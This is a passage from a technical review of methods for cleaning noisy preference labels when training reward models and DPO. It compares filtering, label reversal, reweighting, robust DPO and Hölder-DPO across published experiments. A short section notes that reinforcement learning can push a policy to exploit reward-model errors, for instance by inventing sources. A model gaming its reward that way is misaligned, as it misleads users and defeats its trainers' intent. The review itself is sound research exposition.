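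| Lin and colleagues | Reward models, DPO | Size of a trained model's gap, ignoring its sign | Easy, but not only the easiest |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | DPO | Loss on held-out comparisons | Easy, with more hard ones for larger models |
| Pang and colleagues | DPO | Difference in AI ratings | Easy |
| Qi and colleagues | Reward models, DPO | Gap from a DPO-trained model | Hard |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward models | Average gap from ten reward models | Clear, but not only the clearest |

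*Model size* explains part of the disagreement. Gao, Li and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same 7,000 comparisons, adding them from easy to hard. Performance peaked after 64% of the data for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Wibisono and colleagues also found that the advantage of easy comparisons was greatest for small models. But Qi and colleagues' reward model had only 2 billion parameters, and it still did better with hard comparisons than with random ones. Size seems to affect how many hard comparisons a model can use, but it doesn't explain why the studies found opposite effects.

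Label noise explains the worst comparisons in human data but not all the hard ones. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) found that pairs with a wider gap in AI ratings gave better results, and attributes this to fewer labelling errors. That is plausible, since a small rating error can reverse the label on a close pair but not on a clear one. However, reversing the hardest 40% of labels did not help Gao, Li and colleagues, whereas reversing the lowest 20% helped Wang and colleagues. These results are compatible because Gao, Li and colleagues used a small, carefully curated dataset, and a group as large as 40% would include many close pairs even in HH-RLHF. Easy pairs also gave better results in the oracle study, without noisy labels making the hard ones worse.

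Whether the hard subset seems better than the full dataset depends on which skills the evaluation emphasizes. On the Skywork dataset, training on Qi and colleagues' hard 10% instead of everything raised a reward model's accuracy on difficult chat questions from 69% to 78%, but lowered it on reasoning from 84% to 61%. Overall accuracy fell on three of the four datasets.

Similarly, Lin and colleagues' reward models were about as accurate on test comparisons as models trained on random subsets, but they had higher "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a model gives to the labelled winner. Removing close comparisons can raise that average simply by making the model more confident.

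A fair test of a filter also needs a comparison with a random subset, because training on less data can itself improve results. When Qi and colleagues trained with DPO on Skywork, the length-controlled win rate was 18.1% with all the data, 19.6% with a random tenth and 20.6% with the hard tenth. More than half of the apparent gain from selection therefore came from using less data, perhaps because the training settings suited a shorter run. Lin and colleagues' Mistral model also scored 4.5 percentage points higher with a random 60% of the data than with all of it, though their filter added a further 6 points.

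Two other differences seem at least as important. One is which model measures the gap. A reward model trained on Wang and colleagues' lowest tenth of HH-RLHF did worse than guessing, while one trained on Qi and colleagues' lowest tenth of the same dataset reached 70.5% accuracy on a different test, close to the 71.1% from the full set. The two rankings probably selected different comparisons. Huang, Wu and colleagues note in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* that gaps from a separate reward model and gaps from the language model itself often give contradictory evaluations of the same data. *Less is More* (2025), which favours large gaps, combines both kinds to offset their errors.

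The other difference is the training loss. DPO on two similar responses can lower the probability of both, as in the safety example from the previous section. Pang and colleagues found that close pairs became useful when they switched to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred response and doesn't use the rejected one. A separate reward model scores responses rather than assigning them probabilities, so it doesn't have this problem. Evidence that close pairs harm DPO is therefore a poor reason to delete them from a reward model's training data.

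Papers use "hard" in different senses. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports gains of up to 47% from training on the hardest examples with GRPO, but it measures the difficulty of the prompt, not the gap between two responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied that gap in DPO. They found that pairing the best response with the worst became less effective as they sampled more responses, and that a less extreme rejected response worked better.

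When a reward model's data come from crowd workers, this evidence supports checking or reversing labels with strongly negative gaps. It gives much less support for deleting close comparisons, and little for keeping only the most obvious preferences.

### When the filter makes the same mistakes as the data

Loss-based selection relies on the model being right more often than the labels it rejects. This assumption can fail for a whole class of comparisons because the model learned from the same annotators.

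Suppose annotators are too easily impressed by long answers. In 1,000 comparisons where the long answer is worse, 700 labels favour it and 300 favour the short one. A reward model trained on these labels gives the long answer a 70% chance of winning. The wrong labels have a loss of 0.36 and the correct ones 1.20, so a filter that drops high-loss labels removes the correct labels first.

| | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Reward gap in favour of the worse answer |
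|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 700 | 300 | 0.85 |
| After deleting half of the correct labels | 700 | 150 | 1.54 |
| After doing so again | 700 | 75 | 2.23 |

Each round of filtering makes the model more confident in the error, so the remaining corrections look more suspect. The dataset also appears cleaner because a growing share of the labels agrees with the model.

An ensemble does not correct an error that annotators share, such as favouring long answers. Ten models trained on the same labels in different orders will make different accidental mistakes, which averaging reduces, but all ten will learn to favour long answers. Holding out half of the data, as Gao, Li and colleagues do, prevents the model from memorising the labels it checks, but both halves contain the shared error.

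Using different kinds of model may help less than hoped. Gao, Li and colleagues trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, ten times each on different samples of the data. The models learned 300 test comparisons in nearly the same order every time. This suggests that difficulty is a stable property of a comparison, but it also means that several models may reject the same rare, correct label, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

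How hard a comparison is depends partly on the model. When Gao, Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank the data for a 7-billion-parameter one, the results were slightly worse than when the larger model ranked its own data. A small filter may reject comparisons that a larger model could have learned from. But a closer match between the filter and the model doesn't always help, because a model's mistakes are more likely to persist when it chooses its own data.

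Selecting hard comparisons has the reverse problem. Qi and colleagues' method would keep many of the 300 corrections because their model would give those labels a low probability, but it would keep random labeling mistakes for the same reason. They also acknowledge that a biased selector passes its biases on to the selected data.

The evaluation can also share the error and so fail to reveal it. Several of the studies above trained on UltraFeedback's AI-judged preferences and then measured success with another AI judge. If both judges favour long answers, deleting the labels that disagree with that preference will appear to improve the model. Gao, Li and colleagues report that their filtered models tend to write longer responses, and that the gains are smaller on a measure that adjusts for length.

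Detecting such an error takes information from outside the dataset, such as a small set of trusted labels. For the drug-dose comparison, a pharmacist could quickly correct an error that ten reward models would all make. Another annotator from the same pool might repeat the mistake. If the disputed label reflects a minority view, it may not be a mistake.

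## What happened when preference data were filtered more strictly?

Researchers have not found a filtering strength that works best on every dataset. Deleting more comparisons helped when the errors clustered on close pairs, or when the filter used reward models trained on other data. Deleting close pairs did not help when labels were flipped at random. On UltraFeedback, deleting the comparisons with the lowest reward gaps reduced the trained model's average reward at every filtering strength. The filtering experiments below all trained language models directly on the comparisons, mostly with DPO, while the noise-tolerance tests after them trained reward models.

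### An early experiment with simulated noise

In their 2024 study of noisy preferences, Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a small language model (770 million parameters) on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. They treated a larger reward model's scores as the ground truth. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses, grouped them at random into four pairs, and labelled each pair using those scores plus a controlled amount of noise. They then used the same reward model to measure the trained model's win rate against the starting model.

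They simulated three kinds of noise:

- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise makes errors more likely on close pairs, using the σ(margin/γ) formula described earlier.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score before comparing the two, as an imperfect reward model might.

At the same noise rate, all three did about equal harm. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. DPO still improved the model with 45% of labels wrong, but made it worse at 50%. The effective sample size also falls faster in relative terms as noise rises.

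The filter kept a pair only if the larger reward model gave the better response at least a threshold probability of winning. Each increase of 0.1 in this threshold removed almost 20% of the pairs, and the researchers did not replace them. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the data, yet it consistently improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise, though not under random noise. A threshold of 0.99 hurt performance under every kind of noise because too little data remained.

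These results make sense because the filter removed close pairs regardless of whether their labels were wrong. A threshold of 0.8 removes pairs with a margin below 1.39, and a threshold of 0.99 removes those below 4.6. Random flips are equally common at every margin, so filtering doesn't change the flip rate. Under stochastic noise, most of the errors are in close pairs. In the dialogue task with 20% noise, a label was wrong about 41% of the time at a margin of 0.2 but only 7% of the time at 1.39. By the effective-sample-size formula, which is only a rough guide here, losing half of the pairs is worthwhile if the flip rate falls from 20% to below about 8%.

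This filter relied on the model that defined the right answers, so a developer could not use it in practice. Anyone with such a model could correct every flipped label instead of deleting pairs. The experiment also did not test a filter that deletes labels contradicting the model's scores, which could have caught many of the random flips.

### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on real preference data without adding noise. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers HH-RLHF (160,800 training comparisons), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), UltraFeedback (54,825) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). For each cleaned dataset, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it further with DPO.

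The methods use five kinds of evidence:

- **AI judge:** GPT-4o scores both responses, and the method flags the label if the rejected one scores higher.
- **Reward gap:** eight reward models trained on the dataset itself score each comparison, and the method flags a chosen share with the lowest average gaps.
- **Committee vote:** six public reward models vote on each label. One version flags it if a majority prefer the rejected response, and another requires all six to do so.
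- **Instruction-following difficulty (IFD):** this measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response. One version uses the preferred response alone, and another uses the difference between the two responses.
- **Prompt tags:** these methods keep the 6,000 most varied or most complex prompts and ignore the labels.

The table gives the average reward that a separate reward model assigned to the trained model's responses. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for deleting the flagged comparisons and the second is for reversing their labels.

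| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| AI judge | 6.113 / 5.766 | 4.189 / 3.991 | 6.928 / 5.745 | 5.657 / 5.300 |
| Reward gap | 6.333 / 5.248 | 3.889 / 4.114 | 6.482 / 6.125 | 6.534 / 5.207 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.278 / 6.842 | 4.050 / 4.020 | 3.273 / 3.201 | 5.211 / 5.371 |
| Majority vote | 7.287 / 7.010 | 4.253 / 4.028 | 8.478 / 3.179 | 6.834 / 5.458 |
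| IFD difference | 5.817 / 5.327 | 3.992 / 4.065 | 7.105 / 5.228 | 6.750 / 5.496 |
| IFD, preferred response | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Most varied prompts | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| Most complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Deletion gave a higher average reward than reversal in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Deletion beat leaving the data uncleaned in 13 of them, while reversal did so in only three. Under the break-even rule, one reason may be that deleting a batch can help when 40% of its labels are wrong, but reversing that batch would make 60% of them wrong.

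Yeh and Li found another reason when they read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged comparisons had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. The responses to these prompts were often generic or invented, so the model would learn little whichever one was labeled better.

Their results conflict with two earlier findings on HH-RLHF. Reversing suspect labels helped Wang and colleagues' reward models and the DPO-trained model in *RLTHF*, but here, reversing the labels with the lowest reward gaps lowered the average reward from 6.001 to 5.248. The training procedure may be partly responsible. Reversing a label also changes which response the model learns to imitate before DPO, so a wrong reversal harms both stages of training.

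The majority vote is the stricter filter because it flags everything the unanimous vote does and more. Deleting the labels it flagged gave better results than deleting by unanimous vote on all four datasets. The PKU-SafeRLHF result is hard to explain, and Yeh and Li offer no explanation. Deleting the labels that all six models rejected cut the average reward from 6.318 to 3.273, but also deleting the other labels that the majority vote flagged raised it to 8.478. Two other reward models ranked the results in the same order, so the choice of scorer is probably not the cause. An unlucky training run could be the cause, but reversing labels by either vote also gave an average of about 3.2.

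The benchmark's best evidence for strict filtering comes from deletion by majority vote, which raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of training algorithm and dataset. Across five base models, it did so in 15 of 20 cases, and all five exceptions were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

Besides cleaning the dataset, the committee adds information that the dataset lacks, because its members have up to 70 billion parameters and were trained on other preference data. Another reward model then scores the result, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as the committee. The reward-gap method uses only the dataset being cleaned, and its results were much less consistent.

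The prompt-tag methods kept about 4% of HH-RLHF without checking any labels, yet raised the average reward from 6.001 to more than 6.7. Much of the benefit of cleaning that dataset may therefore come from something other than removing wrong labels. The benchmark cannot show whether the choice of prompts mattered, because it has no random-deletion control like the one in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026).

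Heavy deletion may also do little damage because additional comparisons bring diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of many responses. The gain in true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, deleting half of the 300,000 comparisons would lose about a tenth of the improvement gained by increasing from 600 to 300,000.

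### Is 20% to 30% the best amount to delete?

Yeh and Li also tested deleting between 10% and 40% of the data with two methods, reward gap and IFD difference. They concluded that deleting 20% to 30% works best, though their results only partly support this. That range is about the amount of noise estimated in datasets such as HH-RLHF.

The table covers the reward-gap method. The percentage in brackets is the win-or-tie rate, the share of test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the response at least as highly as one from the model trained on uncleaned data.

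| Share deleted | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 (57%) | 3.992 (58%) | 5.998 (65%) | 5.657 (46%) |
| 20% | 5.931 (66.5%) | 3.889 (68%) | 6.482 (66.5%) | 6.534 (63.5%) |
| 30% | 6.333 (68%) | 3.842 (61.5%) | 5.884 (67%) | 6.401 (60%) |
| 40% | 6.057 (66%) | 3.731 (62%) | 5.870 (70.5%) | 6.544 (61.5%) |

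On UltraFeedback, every increase in filtering lowered the average reward, but the win-or-tie rate never fell below 58%. Across both methods and all four datasets, deletion raised the average reward in 15 of 32 runs, while the win-or-tie rate was above 50% in 30 of the 32.

The two measures also favour different amounts of deletion. Across the eight combinations of method and dataset, average reward was highest at 20% or 30% deletion in three, at 10% in three, at 40% in one, and with no deletion in one. The win-or-tie rate peaked at 20% or 30% in five of the eight, so the recommendation is based mostly on that measure.

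A win-or-tie rate counts every tie as a success, so a rate above 50% does not show that a model improved. If two equally good models tie on a share t of prompts, each has a win-or-tie rate of (1 + t)/2. They would reach the 68% on UltraFeedback if they tied on 36% of prompts.

Some of the disagreements seem too large for ties alone to explain. When Yeh and Li used CPO, a relative of DPO, on HelpSteer2, deletion by majority vote lowered the average reward from 6.920 to 4.305, but the resulting model had a win-or-tie rate of 70.5%. This can happen if a model wins narrowly on most prompts and loses badly on the rest. GPT-4o and the reward model may also judge responses by different criteria. Human judgements agreed well with GPT-4o's in a check on 50 HH-RLHF prompts, but that check covered only one dataset and one cleaning method.

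Random variation also makes it hard to identify the best filtering strength. Each win-or-tie rate comes from 200 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and most differences between neighbouring strengths are no larger than that. The average reward on HH-RLHF falls, rises and falls again as filtering gets stricter, which looks more like variation between training runs than a real effect of strength. Yeh and Li report one result per setting, without error bars.

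The main comparison of 13 methods used whichever of the four strengths gave the best final performance, but a developer has to choose a strength without seeing the final test results. This selection favours the methods with an adjustable strength. Even if all four strengths were equally good, the highest of four independent win-or-tie rates would exceed the true rate by about 3.5 points on average. The measure used to select the strength also varied. For the reward-gap method, the selected strength on UltraFeedback had the highest win-or-tie rate but not the highest average reward, while the one on PKU-SafeRLHF had the highest average reward but not the highest win-or-tie rate.

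Yeh and Li scored the selected versions with two more reward models. By both models' scores, reward-gap deletion made the UltraFeedback model worse. Scores also fell on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, where the main reward model had shown small gains. HH-RLHF was the only dataset on which scores improved under all three reward models. Its crowd-sourced labels contain many errors, so deletion could plausibly help there under the break-even rule.

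The benchmark can't test that explanation directly. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known correct labels, it can't measure how many errors a filter missed or how many honest labels the filter deleted.

### How much noise can reward models tolerate?

Filtering can restore little accuracy if a reward model already ranks responses well despite wrong labels. Shen and colleagues tested how well reward models tolerate wrong labels by flipping labels at random in four datasets and training reward models from four base models. With 30% of labels flipped, the models trained on UltraFeedback kept 93% to 95% of their original accuracy, and those trained on HH-RLHF kept 79% to 93%.

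These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Suppose a reward model is right 70% of the time when trained on the original labels. If it keeps 95% of that accuracy, it is right 66.5% of the time and keeps about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 79%, it is right about 55% of the time and keeps only about a quarter of that advantage. The same share of flipped labels can therefore be a much more serious problem on one dataset than on another.

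On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy on the chat and safety questions changed little until 40% of labels were flipped, but the models' confidence changed much sooner. For one UltraFeedback model, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and actual results) from 0.183 to 0.086. The model had been overconfident, and the flips pulled its predictions towards 50%. This doesn't mean the noise improved the model, because a model that always predicts 50% would have no calibration error on this test but would be useless for ranking.

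In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that learns from graded labels. Annotators rated each HelpSteer2 comparison on a seven-point scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Unlike an ordinary reward model, this model learns where the boundaries between these levels fall.

The researchers replaced some of the labels with random points on the scale. A random label favours each response equally often, so replacing 25% of labels weakens the signal about as much as flipping 12.5% of them.

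| Labels replaced | Roughly equivalent flip rate | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance with 25% of labels replaced matches the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, but RewardBench accuracy fell by almost four points. The drop could be due to chance, since the noisier of two other runs in their study did better by a similar amount.

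Those runs moved labels up or down the scale by one level. Even when they moved every label, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, about the same as with clean labels. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it cannot make the worse response the winner. The result shows that errors about the strength of a preference do little harm, but the runs did not test errors about which response is better.

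These experiments suggest that when label flips are random and fairly rare, a filter that deletes many honest labels can improve accuracy only a little. But a reward model's test accuracy does not fully determine how well it works for training a language model.

### Why the policy can get worse when accuracy holds

Accuracy measures only whether the better response gets the higher score. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between scores, which randomly flipped labels shrink. With 20% of labels flipped, the best-fitting reward gap cannot exceed 1.39, however much better one response is.

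To see the effect on the policy, suppose a language model starts equally likely to give either of two responses. Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward but penalises changes from the starting model. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy gives the better response with probability σ(reward gap). The table assumes the reward model fits each comparison exactly.

| Reward gap from clean labels | Reward gap with 20% flips | Chance of the better response, clean labels | Chance with 20% flips |
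|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 88% | 73% |
| 5 | 1.36 | 99% | 80% |

The reward model ranks pairs with 100% accuracy in both cases, but in the last row the flips raise the policy's chance of giving the worse response from about 1% to 20%. A smaller penalty would undo only part of this damage, because the flips shrink a gap of 1 by 43% and a gap of 5 by 73%, and no single adjustment restores both.

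Small differences in reward also slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, which measures how widely the scores differ among responses the policy is likely to give. When it is low, changing the policy barely changes the expected reward, so each training step makes little progress. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to the variance raised to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

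In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models and used another reward model to supply the true reward. One of the models used for training ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.111. It raised the true reward much more slowly than models that ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. After one pass through the data, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

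Reward model accuracy still matters in longer runs, because the true reward stopped rising sooner with the imperfect models and could then fall as the policy exploited their mistakes.

Razin and colleagues did not flip any labels, so applying their result to noisy feedback is an inference. They also put all the reward models on the same scale before training, a common practice that removes the effect of uniform shrinkage. The size of the gap doesn't matter for some uses of a reward model, such as generating several responses and returning the highest-scoring one, which requires only the correct ranking.

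Their result also suggests that a filter could speed up training without making the reward model more accurate. Deleting honest but surprising labels widens the reward gaps, as described earlier. The policy might then improve faster at first, and someone running a short test would conclude that the filter had removed errors. It would take a longer run to see whether the policy later exploits the reward model's overconfidence.

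Errors that affect few test comparisons can also have a large effect on the policy. Pan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning amplifies a reward model's errors, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest. Suppose a reward model scores confident answers with invented sources far too highly. If such answers appear in 1% of test comparisons, correcting the error could raise accuracy by at most one percentage point. But a policy trained on those scores will learn to invent sources often.

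## Is it better to correct or down-weight suspect labels than to delete them?

With the right weights, keeping suspect labels is never worse than deleting them, because even labels with a 40% flip rate carry some information. But the right weights depend on flip rates that developers rarely know, and the gain is often small. Loss correction restores the size of the reward gaps but not the information lost to flips.

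### The best weight for a suspect label

Suppose a developer can sort labels into groups, for example by annotator, and knows each group's flip rate ε. Giving a group of n labels a weight w multiplies its signal by w and its squared scatter by w². At small margins, the effective sample size becomes

[sum of w × n(1 − 2ε)]² / [sum of w² × n]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when each group's weight is proportional to 1 − 2ε. The effective sample size is then the sum of n(1 − 2ε)² over the groups. No term in that sum can be negative, so deleting a correctly weighted group never increases the effective sample size. The correct weight is zero only when half of the group's labels are flipped. When more than half are flipped, the weight is negative, which means reversing the labels.

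The table applies this to 70,000 labels with 10% flips and 30,000 suspect ones.

| Treatment of the suspect labels | Effective size, 40% of them flipped | Effective size, 25% of them flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Keep at full weight | 38,400 | 50,400 |
| Delete | 44,800 | 44,800 |
| Weight by 1 − 2ε | 46,000 | 52,300 |

At a 40% flip rate, each suspect label gets a quarter of the weight of the others (0.2 against 0.8), and at 25% it gets five-eighths. Weighting adds little if the developer already knows whether it is better to keep or delete the suspect labels. In this example, it beats the better of those two options by at most 9% at any flip rate up to 50%.

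The weights can be approximate. When 40% of the suspect labels are flipped, any weight up to about twice the right one does better than deletion. A developer who mistook that rate for 25% would set the weight too high and get 43,700 effective labels, slightly fewer than with deletion. Mistaking 25% for 40% would set the weight too low but give 49,700, so a low weight is the safer guess. The break-even rule for small batches follows from the same calculation, since full weight is worse than deletion when the right weight is below one-half.

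These weights treat flips as random scatter. A flipped label with a large gradient can also move the model a long way in the wrong direction, which is why Soft-Trim-K down-weights high-impact comparisons. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, take both the flip probability and the gradient into account. For DPO and related methods, they minimise an upper bound on the gradient error and get a weight proportional to

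e^(−λ × flip probability × gradient length)

When λ is near zero, all labels count equally, and as λ grows the rule approaches a hard filter. With λ at 5 and a gradient of length 1, a label with a 40% chance of being flipped gets a weight of 0.14, and one with a 5% chance gets 0.78. A high-impact comparison therefore keeps its weight if its label is almost certainly right. Zhu and colleagues apply the weights to individual tokens (words or parts of words). Since they don't know the flip probabilities, they estimate the weights from how the model ranks the tokens' probabilities.

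### How robust DPO corrects the loss

Robust DPO, the loss correction from Chowdhury and colleagues, combines the loss as labelled, with weight a, and the loss with the label swapped, with weight b. A random flip exchanges the two losses with probability ε. The average equals the clean loss if

(1 − ε)a + εb = 1
and (1 − ε)b + εa = 0

The corrected loss multiplies the loss on the recorded label by a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and the loss on the opposite label by b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), then adds the two, where ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped. At ε = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. If the model scores the better response one point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for an unflipped label and 1.31 for a flipped one. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. When 20% of labels are flipped, the corrected losses average 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on clean data.

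The swapped loss always exceeds the loss as labelled by exactly the reward gap, so the formula simplifies to

corrected loss = ordinary loss − reward gap × ε/(1 − 2ε)

The correction therefore adds the same amount to every label's push, 0.33 when 20% of labels are flipped. In the example, the push from an honest label rises from 0.27 to 0.60, and the push from a flipped label rises from 0.73 to 1.06. The net push towards the better response is then 0.8 × 0.60 − 0.2 × 1.06 = 0.27, the same as with clean labels. Without the correction, it would be 0.07.

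This removes the bias but raises the variance. The losses for honest and flipped labels now differ by 1.67 instead of 1, and at 40% flips they would differ by 5. The extra pushes cancel out over a large dataset but not within a small one. Ordinary training pushes less as the model becomes confident in a label, but the corrected loss keeps falling at a steady rate as the gap between the two predicted rewards widens. A network large enough to memorise individual comparisons can therefore lower the loss without limit.

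A correction that uses a single flip rate treats all labels alike, so it can't recover lost information. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) provide a good test of this in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, using simulations of a linear model, for which DPO and reward-model training have the same loss. They measured the total error in the learned weights and the error in the weights' direction, which determines the ranking. They also tested their own method, RW-DPO, which learns a separate reliability for each label.

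| Method | Random flips: total error | Random flips: direction error | Flips only on clear-cut comparisons: direction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.150 |
| Loss correction | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.147 |
| Trimming | 0.410 | 0.383 | 0.095 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.092 |
| Training on correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.078 |

Under random flips, loss correction reduced the total error by a third but left the direction error unchanged. No method reduced the direction error much. When flips occurred only on clear-cut comparisons, trimming deleted 94% of the flipped labels and 0.4% of the unflipped ones, and did almost as well as RW-DPO. Deletion is therefore a good choice when flipped labels stand out. Clean validation data was available for choosing every method's settings.

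Chowdhury and colleagues' test with film reviews suggests that restoring the size of the gaps can still help a policy. They flipped the labels on 40% of 10,000 comparisons, trained reward models on them and used those models to tune a small language model to write positive reviews. A separate sentiment model scored the reviews at 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.94 with the corrected loss and 0.99 with clean labels. With DPO, the scores were 0.88, 0.99 and 0.99, in the same order. The test left out the closest comparisons, using only pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1.

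### What if the flip rate is wrong or uneven?

Let p be the share of honest annotators who prefer a response, ε the true flip rate and ε′ the rate the developer assumes. The corrected loss is smallest when the model's predicted probability is

½ + (p − ½) × (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε′)

The correction is only partial if the assumed flip rate is too low, and the model becomes overconfident if it is too high. If a developer assumes 20% flips on clean data, the model predicts 83% for a preference shared by 70% of annotators. To fit a preference shared by more than 80%, it would need a probability above 100%, so the reward gap grows without limit. In Luo and colleagues' simulations without any flips, loss correction had an error of 0.445, compared with 0.162 for ordinary training.

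Chowdhury and colleagues did not know the flip rate of HH-RLHF, so they tried four values from 10% to 40% and found that 10% worked best. A developer can check an estimated flip rate by reversing more labels, as *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* did with 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels. If 10% were already flipped, reversing a random 20% of all labels should raise the estimate to 26%.

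Correcting for the average flip rate can distort preferences when errors cluster, even if the average is right. Suppose half of the comparisons have clean labels and the other half have 40% flips, for an average of 20%. After correcting for 20%, a true 70% preference is estimated as 83% in the clean half and 57% in the noisy half. If most of the labels on some topic are flipped, the correction strengthens the error. This helps explain why correction did so badly against the targeted attack on the Stanford data.

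Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested uneven errors by flipping labels according to features of the comparison, such as response length. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a small language model trained with robust DPO ranked 47.7% of test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO. Robust DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO when 10%, 20% or 30% of labels were flipped.

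Their own method reached 70.8% at 40% flips by estimating a flip probability for each comparison. It trains on the probability of seeing the recorded label, allowing for a flip:

loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability the model gives the label. When p = 50%, this loss multiplies the ordinary push by 1 − 2ε, the best weight from the two-group example. It therefore corrects and down-weights a label at the same time. Xu and colleagues' test favoured the method, which estimated flip probabilities from response length, because the simulated flips depended partly on length. Developers usually don't know what causes real annotators' mistakes.

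Robust DPO can also use a different flip rate ε for each group, but simply adding the corrected losses wastes data. On close comparisons, the correction multiplies a label's effect on the gradient by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at 10% flips and 5 at 40%, so the noisiest labels get the most weight. In the two-group example with 40% flips, the effective sample size would fall to 11,600, compared with 44,800 from deletion. Multiplying each group's corrected loss by (1 − 2ε)² restores the best weights.

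A single flip rate per comparison may still not be enough, because annotators who like long answers make more mistakes when the short answer is better. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows the flip rate to differ depending on which answer is better. The best weights then depend on both rates and the strength of the preference.

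### Can the model's own scores replace a known flip rate?

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, which doesn't require a flip rate. It multiplies a label's ordinary push by a factor proportional to p^γ × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the label and γ is a setting that defaults to 2. The more strongly the model's prediction contradicts a label, the less that label can change the model. The table compares a label's push under each loss. Values are comparable only within a column, because the overall scale of each loss is arbitrary.

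| Reward gap | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | Xu and colleagues' loss, ε = 0.2 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

With γ at 2, the Hölder-DPO training loss is 2p³ − 3p², where p is the probability the model assigns to the labeled preference. The losses for a label and its reverse add up to −1. Random flips at rate ε therefore multiply the average loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant, so its minimum stays in the same place at any flip rate below 50%. But the loss doesn't capture how strong a preference is. If 60% of honest annotators prefer one response, the average loss is smallest when the model assigns that preference a probability of 1.

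Hölder-DPO also acts as a soft filter, and like other filters it can suppress correct but surprising labels, such as the drug-dose label from the earlier example. That label, with a reward gap of −2, would have about a sixth as much influence on training as a label on an even comparison. In ordinary DPO it would have nearly twice as much.

The method can also estimate the flip rate ε. If flipped labels have almost no influence, the model fits only the unflipped ones, which make up a share 1 − ε of the data. Fitting a scale factor to the model's predictions estimates that share. This assumes that a correct model gives flipped labels a probability near zero, which is reasonable for clear-cut comparisons but not for close ones.

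Fujisawa and colleagues repeated the film-review test with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped, and Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every rate. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% but too low beyond that. When 40% of the labels were flipped, it estimated 24%, and 93% of the labels it flagged were in fact flipped. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41%, but the share of flagged labels that were flipped fell to 83%.

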